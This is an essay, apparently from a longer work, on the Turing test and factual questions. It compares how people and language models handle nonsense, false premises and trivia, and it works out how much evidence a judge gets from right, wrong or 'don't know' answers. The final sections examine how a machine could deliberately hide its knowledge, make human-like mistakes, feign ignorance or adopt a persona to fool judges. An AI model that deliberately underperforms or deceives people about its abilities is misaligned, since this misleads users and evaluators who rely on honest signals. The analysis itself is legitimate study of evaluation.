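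Lacker's nonsense questions were all open, including how many eyes a foot has, how to sporgle a morgle, and which colourless green ideas sleep furiously. Five-year-olds usually decline to answer that kind of question, so the research on children gives little support to the idea that GPT-3 answered as a human would. The comparison would have been closer if Lacker had asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a foot has more eyes than a blade of grass.

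There is less evidence about adults. In *Is a jumper angrier than a tree?*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) only joke about how a colleague might respond to the title question. Their *Interviewing children and adults* (2001) did include adults, but the questions made sense. They told two short stories to 23 adults and 128 children aged five to nine, then asked about things the stories had mentioned and things they had left out. Everyone did almost perfectly on the answerable questions. When an open question had no answer in the story, most children and most adults correctly said they didn't know. When a closed question had no answer in the story, most of the children and just over a fifth of the adults still answered yes or no.

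The figure of a fifth is very rough because it comes from only 23 adults. The questions were also unanswerable but not nonsensical, and an adult who says "yes" to one is guessing about a story, which is very different from believing that grass has eyes. But the result shows that adults sometimes invent an answer when a one-word answer is enough. Waterman also reports that people were more likely to admit ignorance when they thought the interviewer did not know what had happened. A witness in a Turing test knows that the judge is trying to identify the machine, and may well be more suspicious of an odd question than someone in an ordinary interview.

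### Opinions about laws that do not exist

A question about an invented law is a false-premise question that most people have no way of recognising. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues put one to Americans in a survey that they published in 1980, asking whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. There was no such act. About a third of respondents gave a firm opinion anyway, as the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about Bishop's work, recalls. When interviewers first offered people the chance to say that they had no opinion, the share fell to around one in ten. (A much-repeated figure of 70%, from a 1947 survey about a "Metallic Metals Act", is less trustworthy, because later researchers could not find any documentation for it.)

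In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tested the effect of wording by giving different people different versions of questions about three invented issues. They concluded that people offer opinions on such issues largely because the questions, and the way interviewers handle "don't know", pressure them to answer.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, repeated the exercise in Britain with a "Monetary Control Bill" and an "Agricultural Trade Bill". Only 15% of people took a side on the first and 11% on the second, although the interviewers didn't offer "don't know" as an option. About a fifth to a quarter chose the neutral middle point on the response scale, many of them probably because they had no idea what the bill was. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while those who knew more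 about politics were less likely to, though that effect was weaker.

Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the Agricultural Trade Bill, so the opinions were not random. Sturgis and Smith suspect that these supporters took the bill to be about aid and debt in poor countries, which were in the news at the time. People seem to guess what the question refers to and answer that. GPT-3 seems to have done something similar when it named presidents, since Elizabeth I is a reasonable answer to the related question of who ruled the English in 1600.

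Giving people and GPT-3 a way to decline also had similar effects. Americans gave far fewer opinions on the invented act once they could say they had none, and GPT-3 gave far fewer answers to nonsense once its prompt included "yo be real". The causes are presumably different, since respondents may not want to look ignorant in front of an interviewer, while GPT-3 was only continuing the pattern in its prompt.

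The comparison fails because one mistake is easier to detect than the other. Governments pass many laws that few citizens have heard of, so people can sensibly assume that a pollster is asking about a real one, but they need no specialist knowledge to see that a blade of grass has no eyes.

### Mistakes that people overlook

People sometimes answer a question even though they know its premise is false. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people reply "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this "Moses illusion" in 1981. In their first experiment, people saw each question for five seconds. Four of the questions contained a substitution like this, and people answered 52.3% of them as if the wording were correct. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false,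 the figure was 26.5%.

Social pressure doesn't explain this very well. Erickson and Mattson had told people that some questions might contain a mistake, so pointing one out was part of the task. People failed to notice because the wrong word was so close to the right one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible to whom God speaks, and if the question names Nixon instead, people are much less likely to miss the mistake. A shared name can also make people miss it. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about Louis Armstrong's famous line on first stepping onto the moon, though they know he was a jazz musician.

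Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people also notice these mistakes more often when they meet more of them. GPT-3 likewise did better at spotting bad questions when its prompt included a warning about them, so it would be unfair to dismiss its success merely because of the warning. People in the study still overlooked many of the mistakes, though they later showed that they knew the right facts.

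*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the Moses illusion to question a common inference about language models. Early and small models often answered "two" as well, which suggests that they matched the question to a familiar pattern without checking each part. But people do much the same, and nobody concludes that they know nothing about the Bible. A model's failure on such a question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. The argument works well for the Moses question, which people get wrong around half the time, but it does not obviously extend to Lacker's question about a blade of grass. Grass is much less similar to an animal than Moses is to Noah, and the human results suggest that the illusion weakens as similarity decreases.

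For a few years, language models made mistakes of this more human kind. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on new variants of the Moses question, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills, and on short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Models of GPT-3's generation made human-like errors, but these had disappeared by GPT-4. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gave an early ChatGPT trivia questions from a human experiment, including one that calls Snoopy a cat and asks which comic strip he is in. ChatGPT reported some of the mistakes in questions with a closely related wrong word, and never reported a mistake in the undistorted questions.

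### Newer models on nonsense and false premises

Recent tests use nonsense that is much harder to spot than Lacker's. In 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, reported on Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2. The benchmark's 100 questions use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics in ways that make no sense. AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"* quotes one about how much of the variation in a company's quarterly earnings comes from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colours of its financial dashboards. Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense.

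Across 88 combinations of model and settings, the share of replies with clear pushback ranged from 2% for OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 reached 78%. The best results for OpenAI and Google were both 48%, from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their scores, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so they use the extra time to work out an answer rather than to challenge the question.

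An independent critique of the benchmark, *BullshitBench v2*, offers another explanation. It argues that the scoring conflates noticing the nonsense with refusing to go along with it. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three graders marked this a complete failure. About 6% of the replies in the lowest category contained explicit signs that the model had noticed a problem. Reasoning tended to lengthen the answers of models other than Claude, and an objection can be easy to miss in a long answer.

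The children in Waterman's experiment also answered questions they knew were silly, so the distinction is fair. But 6% is a small share, and most of the low scores could still be real failures to notice. The critique also accepts that a user is no better off if the model detects a problem and then gives a detailed answer anyway. A Turing test judge is in the same position, since the judge sees only the reply.

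Arena gives no scores for people, so it doesn't provide the human comparison missing from Lacker's test. That comparison would be hard to make. An accountant would probably laugh at the question about fonts, but someone who has never heard of an earnings report might treat it the way British respondents treated the Monetary Control Bill, or just say "no idea".

Results on false premises are also mixed. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. *MultiHoax* (2025) used questions that hide the false premise behind several linked facts, and the six models it tested did far worse. The best, a version of Claude, was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for GPT-4 and 6.6% for a small DeepSeek model.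 Those six models are old by now, and the questions are deliberately hard.

Small models can still invent answers to nonsense questions, as GPT-3 did. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used 110 questions with false premises, such as a request for a property of something that does not exist, to test a model that runs on the user's own device. The model invented answers to 69.1% of the questions. A comparable Gemma model did so for about 26% and a Llama model for about 13%, so small size alone does not explain the failure. The on-device model was also generally willing to answer ordinary questions, refusing only 0.7% of 150.

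Most of these tests use questions that researchers invented, and it is not always obvious which ones have an answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) mentions that FalseQA, a public collection of such questions, contained "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" twice, once as answerable and once as unanswerable. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of these questions have a false premise. Five models answered them as fluently as the sound ones, and the models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling the two kinds apart. Asking the models directly helped only a little. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with a false premise.

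The form of the question affects models as well as children. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) compared unsupported premises that a model could use to work out an answer with ones that it could not. On a set of school-level arithmetic problems, four models flagged the usable premises 8 to 30 percentage points less often than the others, and were 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely to commit to an answer when given them. Sometimes a model wrote that it had no financial information about an item, then used an invented price for the same item without comment when the question included one. Madiraju notes that, because the instructions never told the models to reject such premises, a model may have recognized that the price was unsupported and still worked out what would follow if it were right, as a person doing a school exercise would.

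## What a right or wrong answer tells a judge

In 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, two researchers argued that factual, arithmetical and yes-or-no questions are "irreversible", meaning that a judge can't work out from the answer, even a wrong one, whether a person or a machine gave it. In the same way, nobody can tell from a mown lawn whether a person or a robot mowed it. Answering a "reversible" question, such as how many feet fit in a shoe, takes some grasp of meaning and context, and GPT-3 answered that question badly.

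Critics replied that any kind of question can reveal a machine if people and machines answer it differently enough. Even "yes" can be informative. When Salvador Dalí appeared on the television panel game *What's My Line?* in 1957, he said yes to so many questions about his occupation that a blindfolded panellist asked whether he was a human being. Arithmetic can help because people and GPT-3 made different mistakes. GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 for x + 40,000 = 100,000, where most people would ignore the zeros. Trivia can reveal a machine because it answers too well. The critics expected trivia to work better than nonsense for detecting later models, unless developers deliberately limited those models' recall.

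The critics were right about the principle, and a short calculation shows how much a judge can learn from one answer.

### The value of one answer

Suppose a person answers a certain question correctly with probability h and a machine does so with probability m. Before the question, the judge thinks the witness is equally likely to be either, so the odds of "machine" are 1 to 1. A right answer multiplies those odds by m/h, and a wrong answer by (1 − m)/(1 − h). Statisticians call these factors likelihood ratios. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the witness is a machine, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is a person.

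Waldoch (2021), in *GPT-3 vs Water Cooler Trivia participants*, tested GPT-3 on 156 questions from a company he co-founded, which sends weekly quizzes to teams at work. The questions were chosen to cover a range of subjects and levels of difficulty, and at least 500 players had already answered each one. GPT-3 got 73% right, against an average of 52% for the players. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the respondent is a machine by 0.73/0.52, or 1.40, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.27/0.48, or 0.56.

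If a judge put one question of this kind to 100 people and 100 copies of GPT-3, 52 of the people and 73 of the copies would answer correctly. A right answer would then come from a machine 58% of the time (73 out of 125), and a wrong answer 36% of the time (27 out of 75). Guessing from the answer would therefore be only a little better than tossing a coin.

Current models know far more than GPT-3 did. If we assume that one would get 98% of the same questions right, the factors become 1.88 for a right answer and 0.04 for a wrong one. If the answers are independent, the judge can multiply the factors for several questions, so ten right answers in a row give odds of about 565 to 1 for "machine". The table shows how the evidence changes with the machine's accuracy when people get 52% right, though only the 73% comes from a real machine.

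| Machine's accuracy | Factor for a right answer | Factor for a wrong answer | After ten right answers in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.38 | 1.67 | About 14,000 to 1 for "person" |
| 52% | 1 | 1 | Even odds |
| 73% (GPT-3) | 1.40 | 0.56 | About 30 to 1 for "machine" |
| 98% | 1.88 | 0.04 | About 565 to 1 for "machine" |

When h equals m, the score gives the judge no evidence. This is the only case in which a factual question is irreversible, provided the judge looks only at whether the answer is right. A right answer suggests a person when m is below h and a machine when m is above h. Machines have overtaken people, so advice that made sense for catching a weak chatbot is now backwards. This assumes that the machine answers as well as it can, which a machine trying to pass has no reason to do.

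A wrong answer can be much stronger evidence than a right one. A right answer can multiply the odds of "machine" by at most 1/h, which is 1.92 here, even if the machine knows everything, but there is no such limit on how far a wrong answer can move the odds towards "person". If the machine is right 98% of the time, one mistake is evidence of 24 to 1 for "person". At 99% it would be 48 to 1, and at 95% about 10 to 1, so the strength of this evidence depends on the machine's small error rate, which the judge is unlikely to know well. At 98%, a judge who hears nine right answers and one wrong one should still favour "machine", at about 12 to 1. After eight right and two wrong, the judge should favour "person", at between 3 and 4 to 1.

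### Why ten right answers prove less than 565 to 1

The figure of 565 comes from treating every person as an average player with a 52% chance on each question, but people differ in skill. Waldoch reports that 37% of participants had beaten GPT-3's 73% on their most recent quiz. Somebody who has answered nine questions correctly is probably good at trivia, and has a much better than 52% chance of getting the tenth right.

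Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine people in ten get 48% of the questions right and the tenth gets 90%. The average is still about 52%. One of the nine would get ten in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts, but the expert would do it about 35% of the time. Overall, about 3.5% of people would get all ten right, compared with 82% of machines, so the odds that the witness is a machine fall from 565 to 1 to about 23 to 1. The judge can still be fairly confident. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the witness is an unusually well-informed person, and more questions of the same kind would reduce that doubt only slowly.

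In the three-party game, the judge can put the same question to both witnesses and knows that exactly one of them is human. If both are right, the judge learns nothing about which is which, because the chance of that result is h × m whichever witness is the human. The same is true if both are wrong. The judge learns something only from a split, where one witness is right and the other wrong, and the factors for the two answers then multiply. With GPT-3's figures, the witness who was right is 2.5 times as likely to be the machine as the human. With the 98% model, the figure is 45, and about half of all questions would produce a split.

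### Which questions are worth asking

A judge who wants the person and the machine to answer differently should ask about things that the machine knows and the person doesn't. The blog post *The General Knowledge Turing Test* makes part of this argument. The blogger played the human against a second copy of ChatGPT, with ChatGPT as the judge, and expected questions about emotions and inner life. Instead, the judge asked for the capital of Spain, the director of *The Godfather* and the formula for the area of a circle. It then mistook the human for the machine, explaining that short answers were typical of AI. The blogger concluded that judges should ask school-level maths and geography questions, and decide that whoever gets something wrong is the human.

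Easy questions rarely help a judge tell the machine from the person, because most people get them right too. About 91.5% of the American students in the norms by Nelson and Narens could name the capital of France. If the machine never misses it, both witnesses will say "Paris" eleven times out of twelve, and the judge will have wasted a turn. A question that one person in a hundred can answer is much better. If the machine gets it right 98% of the time, one witness will nearly always be right and the other wrong. A right answer then multiplies the odds of "machine" by 98, which is about as much evidence as seven right answers to ordinary quiz questions.

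Kevin Lacker drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact when he advised judges not to use obscure trivia, on which GPT-3 did better than people. His advice makes sense if a judge is looking only for wrong answers, but a correct answer that few people would know can also reveal the machine.

On very easy questions, the blogger's rule can even shift a judge's estimate in the wrong direction. Waldoch found that GPT-3 correctly answered 91% of the questions that more than three-quarters of players had got right. If 95% of people know the answer to one of these and GPT-3 has a 91% chance of getting it right, a wrong answer multiplies the odds of "machine" by 1.8. GPT-3 also missed all three questions that asked for a pair of rhyming words to fit a clue. On the hardest questions, which at most a quarter of players had got right, it scored 52%, so a right answer at least doubled the odds of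 "machine". The overall factors of 1.40 and 0.56 are averages over very different questions, and a judge who knows how hard a question is for people can make a better estimate than either factor gives.

### Which wrong answer the witness gives

A machine and a person can get similar scores but make different kinds of mistakes. Waldoch recalls the 2011 matches of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* between IBM's Watson computer and two champions, Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings. Watson answered 74 clues and got 66 right, or 89%. Rutter got 22 out of 25 and Jennings 26 out of 30, a combined 87%. Anyone who saw only these records would have almost no idea which was the machine. But Watson also answered "Toronto" to a clue in a category called "U.S. Cities", which few people good enough to be on the programme would have done.

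The same calculation works for particular answers. The judge divides the chance that a machine gives this exact answer by the chance that a person does. In the Spanish norms described earlier, 45% of students thought China was the country that uses the yen. Suppose a machine says "Japan" 98% of the time and "China" 1% of the time. "China" is then evidence of about 45 to 1 for "person". Suppose instead that the witness says "Peru", which perhaps one person in a thousand would say and a malfunctioning machine might say one time in 200. That is evidence of 5 to 1 for "machine", even though "China" and "Peru" are both wrong.

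The first of these figures assumes that the machine rarely says "China". This could be because it makes few mistakes of any kind or because its mistakes differ from people's. The evidence supports the first explanation much better. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), when language models fail to recall a fact, they tend to give names that are better known than the right one, or that more often appear alongside the subject of the question. A model that got Australia's capital wrong would presumably say "Sydney", as a person would.

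In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes as students. They used 3,202 multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students, and models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. When the models erred, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. The largest model made about a quarter as many mistakes as the smallest (435 against 1,781), but its mistakes were, if anything, slightly more common among students.

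Whether this helps a judge also depends on how often *students* who err pick the most popular wrong option. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question on which 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last, so 46% of those who are wrong choose the most popular one. A model that does so in 59% of its wrong answers makes the popular mistake more consistently than people do. Once the judge has taken into account that the witness was wrong, the popularity of the mistake would point slightly towards a machine.

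The question format matters because a judge usually asks open questions. Liu and colleagues also had the models score the text of each option without seeing the others, which is a little closer to an open question. In that format, the models chose the students' most common mistake only 39 to 44% of the time.

An older comparison, *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), found the same resemblance in answers that people and models wrote themselves. One question defined X as a man and Y as a woman and asked about XYxx. Both people and models took it to refer to being transgender, but it meant a family with two boys.

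Machines also share mistakes with each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, where their general habits in choosing options would have produced about five matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 pointed the same way but could have been chance. The models also kept returning to the shared mistakes when asked repeatedly. A judge therefore needs to know whether a mistake is common among people or among models. A mistake that many people make points to a person, but one that several models and few people make would be one of the best signs of a machine.

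### When the witness says "I don't know"

An abstention has its own factor, so combining abstentions with wrong answers loses information. The table compares the students in the German norms with two invented machines that are each right 90% of the time. One nearly always guesses when it doesn't know, and the other nearly always admits it. The factors are again for "machine".

| Reply | Students | Machine that guesses | Factor | Machine that admits ignorance | Factor |
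|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 37% | 90% | 2.4 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Wrong | 23% | 9.6% | 0.42 | 1% | 0.04 |
| No answer | 40% | 0.4% | 0.01 | 9% | 0.23 |

If the machine guesses when it doesn't know, "no idea" favors "person" by 100 to 1, while a wrong answer favors it by only about 2 to 1. If the machine admits ignorance, a wrong answer is the stronger sign of a person. A judge who recorded only "not right" would use a factor of 0.16 for both replies and both machines, which would be far off in most of these cases.

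Many real models seem to be closer to the guesser, at least on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people can answer, more than half of them about pictures. When a model didn't give the right answer, it declined to give a definite one only about 4% of the time. The German students left blank nearly two-thirds of the questions they didn't get right. The comparison is loose, because a person or model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph has no reason to say "I don't know".

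Models differ more in how often they sound unsure. Kelly and colleagues used one of the 18 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to label the failed answers. In the cases it examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Because the labelling did not cover right answers, it can't show whether any of these models hedge more when they are wrong. But for a judge, it means a confident error is more typical of some machines than of others.

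### Whether people and machines miss the same questions

So far, each question has had its own h and m, and a judge would like to know how the two are related. A wrong answer to an easy question would sometimes be a sign of a machine if the questions machines find hard were unrelated to the ones people find hard, but never if machines missed only what people also miss.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure for this, which they call error consistency. Two witnesses answer the same questions, and we count how often they match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Good witnesses will match on many questions by chance, just because each is usually right, so the measure subtracts the matches that their scores alone would predict. If the first is right with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected share of matches is pq + (1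 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is then:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two witnesses answer 100 questions and each gets 80 right. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect them both to be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so they would match on 68. Now suppose they both miss the same 12 questions and each misses another 8 alone, so they match on 84. Then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway from chance to a perfect match. A κ of zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and a negative κ means they tend to miss different questions.

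The measure has two limits that matter for language models. It ignores what the wrong answers were, so wrong answers of "Sydney" and "Peru" to the same question count as a match. It also can't get far above zero when the scores are very different. If a person gets 52 questions right out of 100 and a machine gets 98, they can match on at most 54, even if the person also missed both questions the machine got wrong. About 52 matches would be expected by chance, so κ can't exceed about 0.04. The measure is therefore most useful when the two scores are close.

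Geirhos and colleagues applied it to object recognition, using pictures such as those of an object with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but about 0.07 between a person and a standard image-recognition network, so people and networks evidently found different pictures hard. A network modelled on the primate brain was no more consistent with people. Networks were far more consistent with each other, with κ reaching 0.79 for one pair on line drawings.

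For language models, the nearest equivalent comes from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), in which people and models used the same search engine to answer questions about a collection of 800 documents. The human searchers and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both got about 82% right, so κ is a fair measure here. It was only 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar scores. Of the 500 test questions, only the model got 54 wrong and only the people got 53 wrong. When only the people failed, they had usually found the right page and misread it. When only the model failed, it was as likely to have missed the document as to have misread it. This task tests searching and reading more than general knowledge, so the result may not apply to a quiz.

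*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how hard exam questions were for real candidates with how hard they were for 21 language models. On a scale where 1 means that both groups rank the questions in the same order, agreement was 0.13 for American medical licensing questions, about 0.3 for two sets of reading questions and 0.39 for school mathematics. Agreement was low partly because the models found so few questions difficult. At least nine in ten models could answer each of three-quarters of the medical questions, which leaves few differences to rank. The same was true of 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for people.

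Very few questions were easy for people but hard for the models. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, most of the models got at most 1.3% wrong in any of the four exams. A judge can therefore often identify a machine because it answers an obscure question correctly, but very rarely because it gets an easy exam question wrong.

Other results show more overlap. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of 200 Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed, and a manual check found no single reason for its success. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models had similar trouble with particular everyday reasoning questions, including pairs that differ by a single word. People's errors were too consistent for carelessness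 or guessing to explain them all.

These findings are consistent if difficulty depends partly on the question and partly on who is answering. A rare word is rare for everyone, so it makes a puzzle harder for both people and models. But current models easily do long calculations that people find tedious, and they struggle to count overlapping objects in a photograph, which people find easy.

Kelly and colleagues found this reversal when they compared types of task. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions without tools. They did worst on mathematical and verbal reasoning (76 to 77% right) and best on pictures (84%). The 18 models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers wrote the questions to make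 models fail, and the models' scores come only from the 136 questions that passed later checks.

A judge in Turing's game can only type, so the judge can't set most of the tasks that these models still have trouble with. The remaining tasks are largely text tasks, which the models usually get right and people often get wrong. In one question, Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty in reply. A judge who took answering a false-premise question without challenging the premise as a sign of a machine would have misidentified all three.

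## Whether a machine must hide what it knows

Turing expected that a machine might give itself away by being right too often, though he had arithmetic in mind, not trivia. He considers the claim that no machine will ever make mistakes and finds it an odd complaint. Read sympathetically, he suggests, it may mean that a judge could set some arithmetic problems and the machine would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine built for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the judge.

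### The wrong sum and the tricks

The sum in Turing's specimen dialogue may be an example. The witness adds 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A person who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column would get exactly this answer. Turing doesn't say whether he planned this, or even whether this witness is the machine. But the error fits his reply, because he adds that a faulty machine would probably reveal itself by making an unsuitable kind of mistake. Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, likewise allows the machine a long pause and a "plausibly incorrect answer" when the judge asks it to multiply large numbers.

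In a less famous passage, Turing explains how to choose the mistakes. He imagines a digital computer trying to pass as a differential analyser, an older type of calculating machine whose results are slightly inexact. If the judge asks for the value of π, the computer should pick an answer at random instead of giving its best figure, choosing 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.15 with 0.19, 3.13 with 0.15, and occasionally 3.12 or 3.16. This lets it pass as the less accurate machine, but only if it has a good estimate of how often that machine gives each answer.

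Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, saying that the machine is "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like" and that the judge may ask anything. He also denied that computers are infallible. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who quotes the script in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, thinks the permitted tricks include pretending to be a foreigner who knows little of the local culture. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that competed in 2014, did something similar by claiming to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. This excused the chatbot's real ignorance, and a language model could use the same character to make false ignorance believable.

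### Why extra knowledge counts against the machine

The judge is looking for differences between a machine and a person, and knowing more than the person is a difference. Turing makes the same point in reverse when he says that a man who tried to pass as a computer would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He accepts that the game may therefore be unfair to a machine that thinks in its own way. He calls this objection "very strong" but says it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway.

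Because the machine can't see the other witness's answers, it can't match what that particular person knows, but it can try to hide enough to match the group the person comes from. If half of the people in the group can answer a question, the machine should get it right half the time, so that a right answer doesn't help the judge tell the machine from the person.

Real judges don't know how many people can answer each question, so a machine might do even better by exaggerating human ignorance. Turing admits that imitating a person may not be the machine's best strategy, although he doubts that the difference is large. If judges think "no idea" is a more human reply than it is, a machine that says it more often than people do could win more than half its games. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, which shows that a machine can seem more human to judges than the actual humans do, though not necessarily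 for this reason.

### People whom judges took for machines

If extra knowledge makes a machine look like a machine, it should sometimes make a person look like one too. This happened at the first Loebner Prize contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, which Stuart Shieber describes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Ten judges spent about fourteen minutes at each terminal. Every witness, human or program, kept to one topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays. The Shakespeare witness was Cynthia Clay, a writer who knew the plays very well. A judge decided that she was a program, reasoning that no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

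This is only one judge's remark, but the judge gave knowledge as the reason for the verdict, which makes it better evidence than a verdict alone. The judge was also wrong about the machines of the time. A chatbot in 1991 could produce little about Shakespeare beyond what its programmer had typed in, so a detailed answer about the plays should have been strong evidence of a person. The judge seems to have thought of computers as vast stores of facts, which describes today's language models much better than the programs of 1991.

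Mistakes of this kind are called the "confederate effect", after the human confederates who sit at the hidden terminals. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, describe an Oxford philosophy professor and his students who took part in nine tests in 2008. They identified both witnesses correctly in only five, and in the other four they took people for machines and machines for people. Yet the group then published a paper saying that it had been easy to tell the people from the machines. Warwick and Shah don't explain the mistakes, so these cases show that confident judges can misjudge people, but not that too much knowledge caused the mistakes.

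Such mistakes also affect the machine's score. In Warwick and Shah's contests, judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure, so a judge could call both witnesses machines. If a "right identification" means getting both right, the machine then gains a point because of something the person did. Warwick and Shah find this troublesome and count only the games in which the judge failed to recognise the machine. In Jones and Bergen's version, the judge must pick exactly one witness as the human, so a judge who rejects the person for knowing too much also picks the machine.

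### Three reasons it might not have to

A machine has less need to hide its knowledge if the human witness is also an expert. Suppose the person can answer 90% of the questions in a subject and the machine 98%. Ten right answers in a row then favour "machine" by only about 2.3 to 1, so the machine can safely show almost everything it knows. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that an organiser can make the machine's task easier or harder by choosing human players of a different age or linguistic ability.

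This works for one subject at a time. An expert on Shakespeare is usually not also an expert on organic chemistry, Finnish grammar and the rules of cricket, so a judge who changes the subject will soon notice a witness who is an expert in all of them. The judge also has to believe that the witness could be an expert. Judges mistook Clay for a machine even though she really was an expert.

Another reply is that the judge may not hold knowledge against a witness. Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines, and people who have never thought about what machines know may be impressed by a good answer. The questions may also require little knowledge. In one pair of conversations that Warwick and Shah print from a 2014 contest at the Royal Society, the judge asks how the witnesses are, whether one is interested in artificial intelligence and whether the other has a favourite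 television programme.

A machine can beat that judge without hiding anything. But it can't choose its judges, and a single judge who asks a hard question on purpose will cause it trouble. So to pass against every judge, it still has to be able to hide what it knows. The experiments with language models described next give some idea of which kind of judge is more common.

The organisers could also forbid factual questions. Early Loebner contests restricted judges by topic instead. According to Education Week (1993), referees at the 1992 contest walked around the room to keep judges to the assigned subjects, which included cooking, pets and bad marriages. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science claims that Turing's own test excludes the trick questions that computer scientists like to ask chatbots. That claim is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that the judge may ask anything, and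 a plain question about a capital city is not a trick question anyway.

A ban on factual questions wouldn't stop knowledge from coming out in ordinary conversation, as it does in Turing's exchange about Mr Pickwick. It could also protect a weak machine, which might pass only because nobody was allowed to ask it about facts. After the 1991 contest, Shieber asked the programmer of the winning entry to think of questions that would expose it, and every question he came up with broke the rules. The 1995 contest dropped the limits on topics.

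The first reply therefore reduces how much a machine must hide, and the other two depend on the judge not looking for knowledge that people are unlikely to have. A machine that knows far more than the human witnesses must hide some of its knowledge in an unrestricted game if the judge has a rough idea of what people know.

### What it takes to seem ignorant

A machine can easily give wrong answers, but it is harder to make their pattern believable. Suppose people get 52% of a set of quiz questions right and a machine knows 98% of the answers. The machine could lower its score to 52% by spoiling nearly half of its right answers at random. Its score would then match the human average, but it would miss the capital of France almost half the time, whereas only 8.5% of the American students in the 1980 norms did, so a miss would favour "machine" by more than 5 to 1. On a question that one person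 in a hundred can answer, the machine would still be right about half the time, and each right answer would favour "machine" by about 50 to 1.

To avoid this, the machine needs to estimate how many people know each fact. Published norms cover a few hundred questions, but the judge can ask about anything. People aren't especially good at such estimates themselves, as the German norms showed. The machine also needs to predict which wrong answer people give, so it says "Sydney" and not "Perth".

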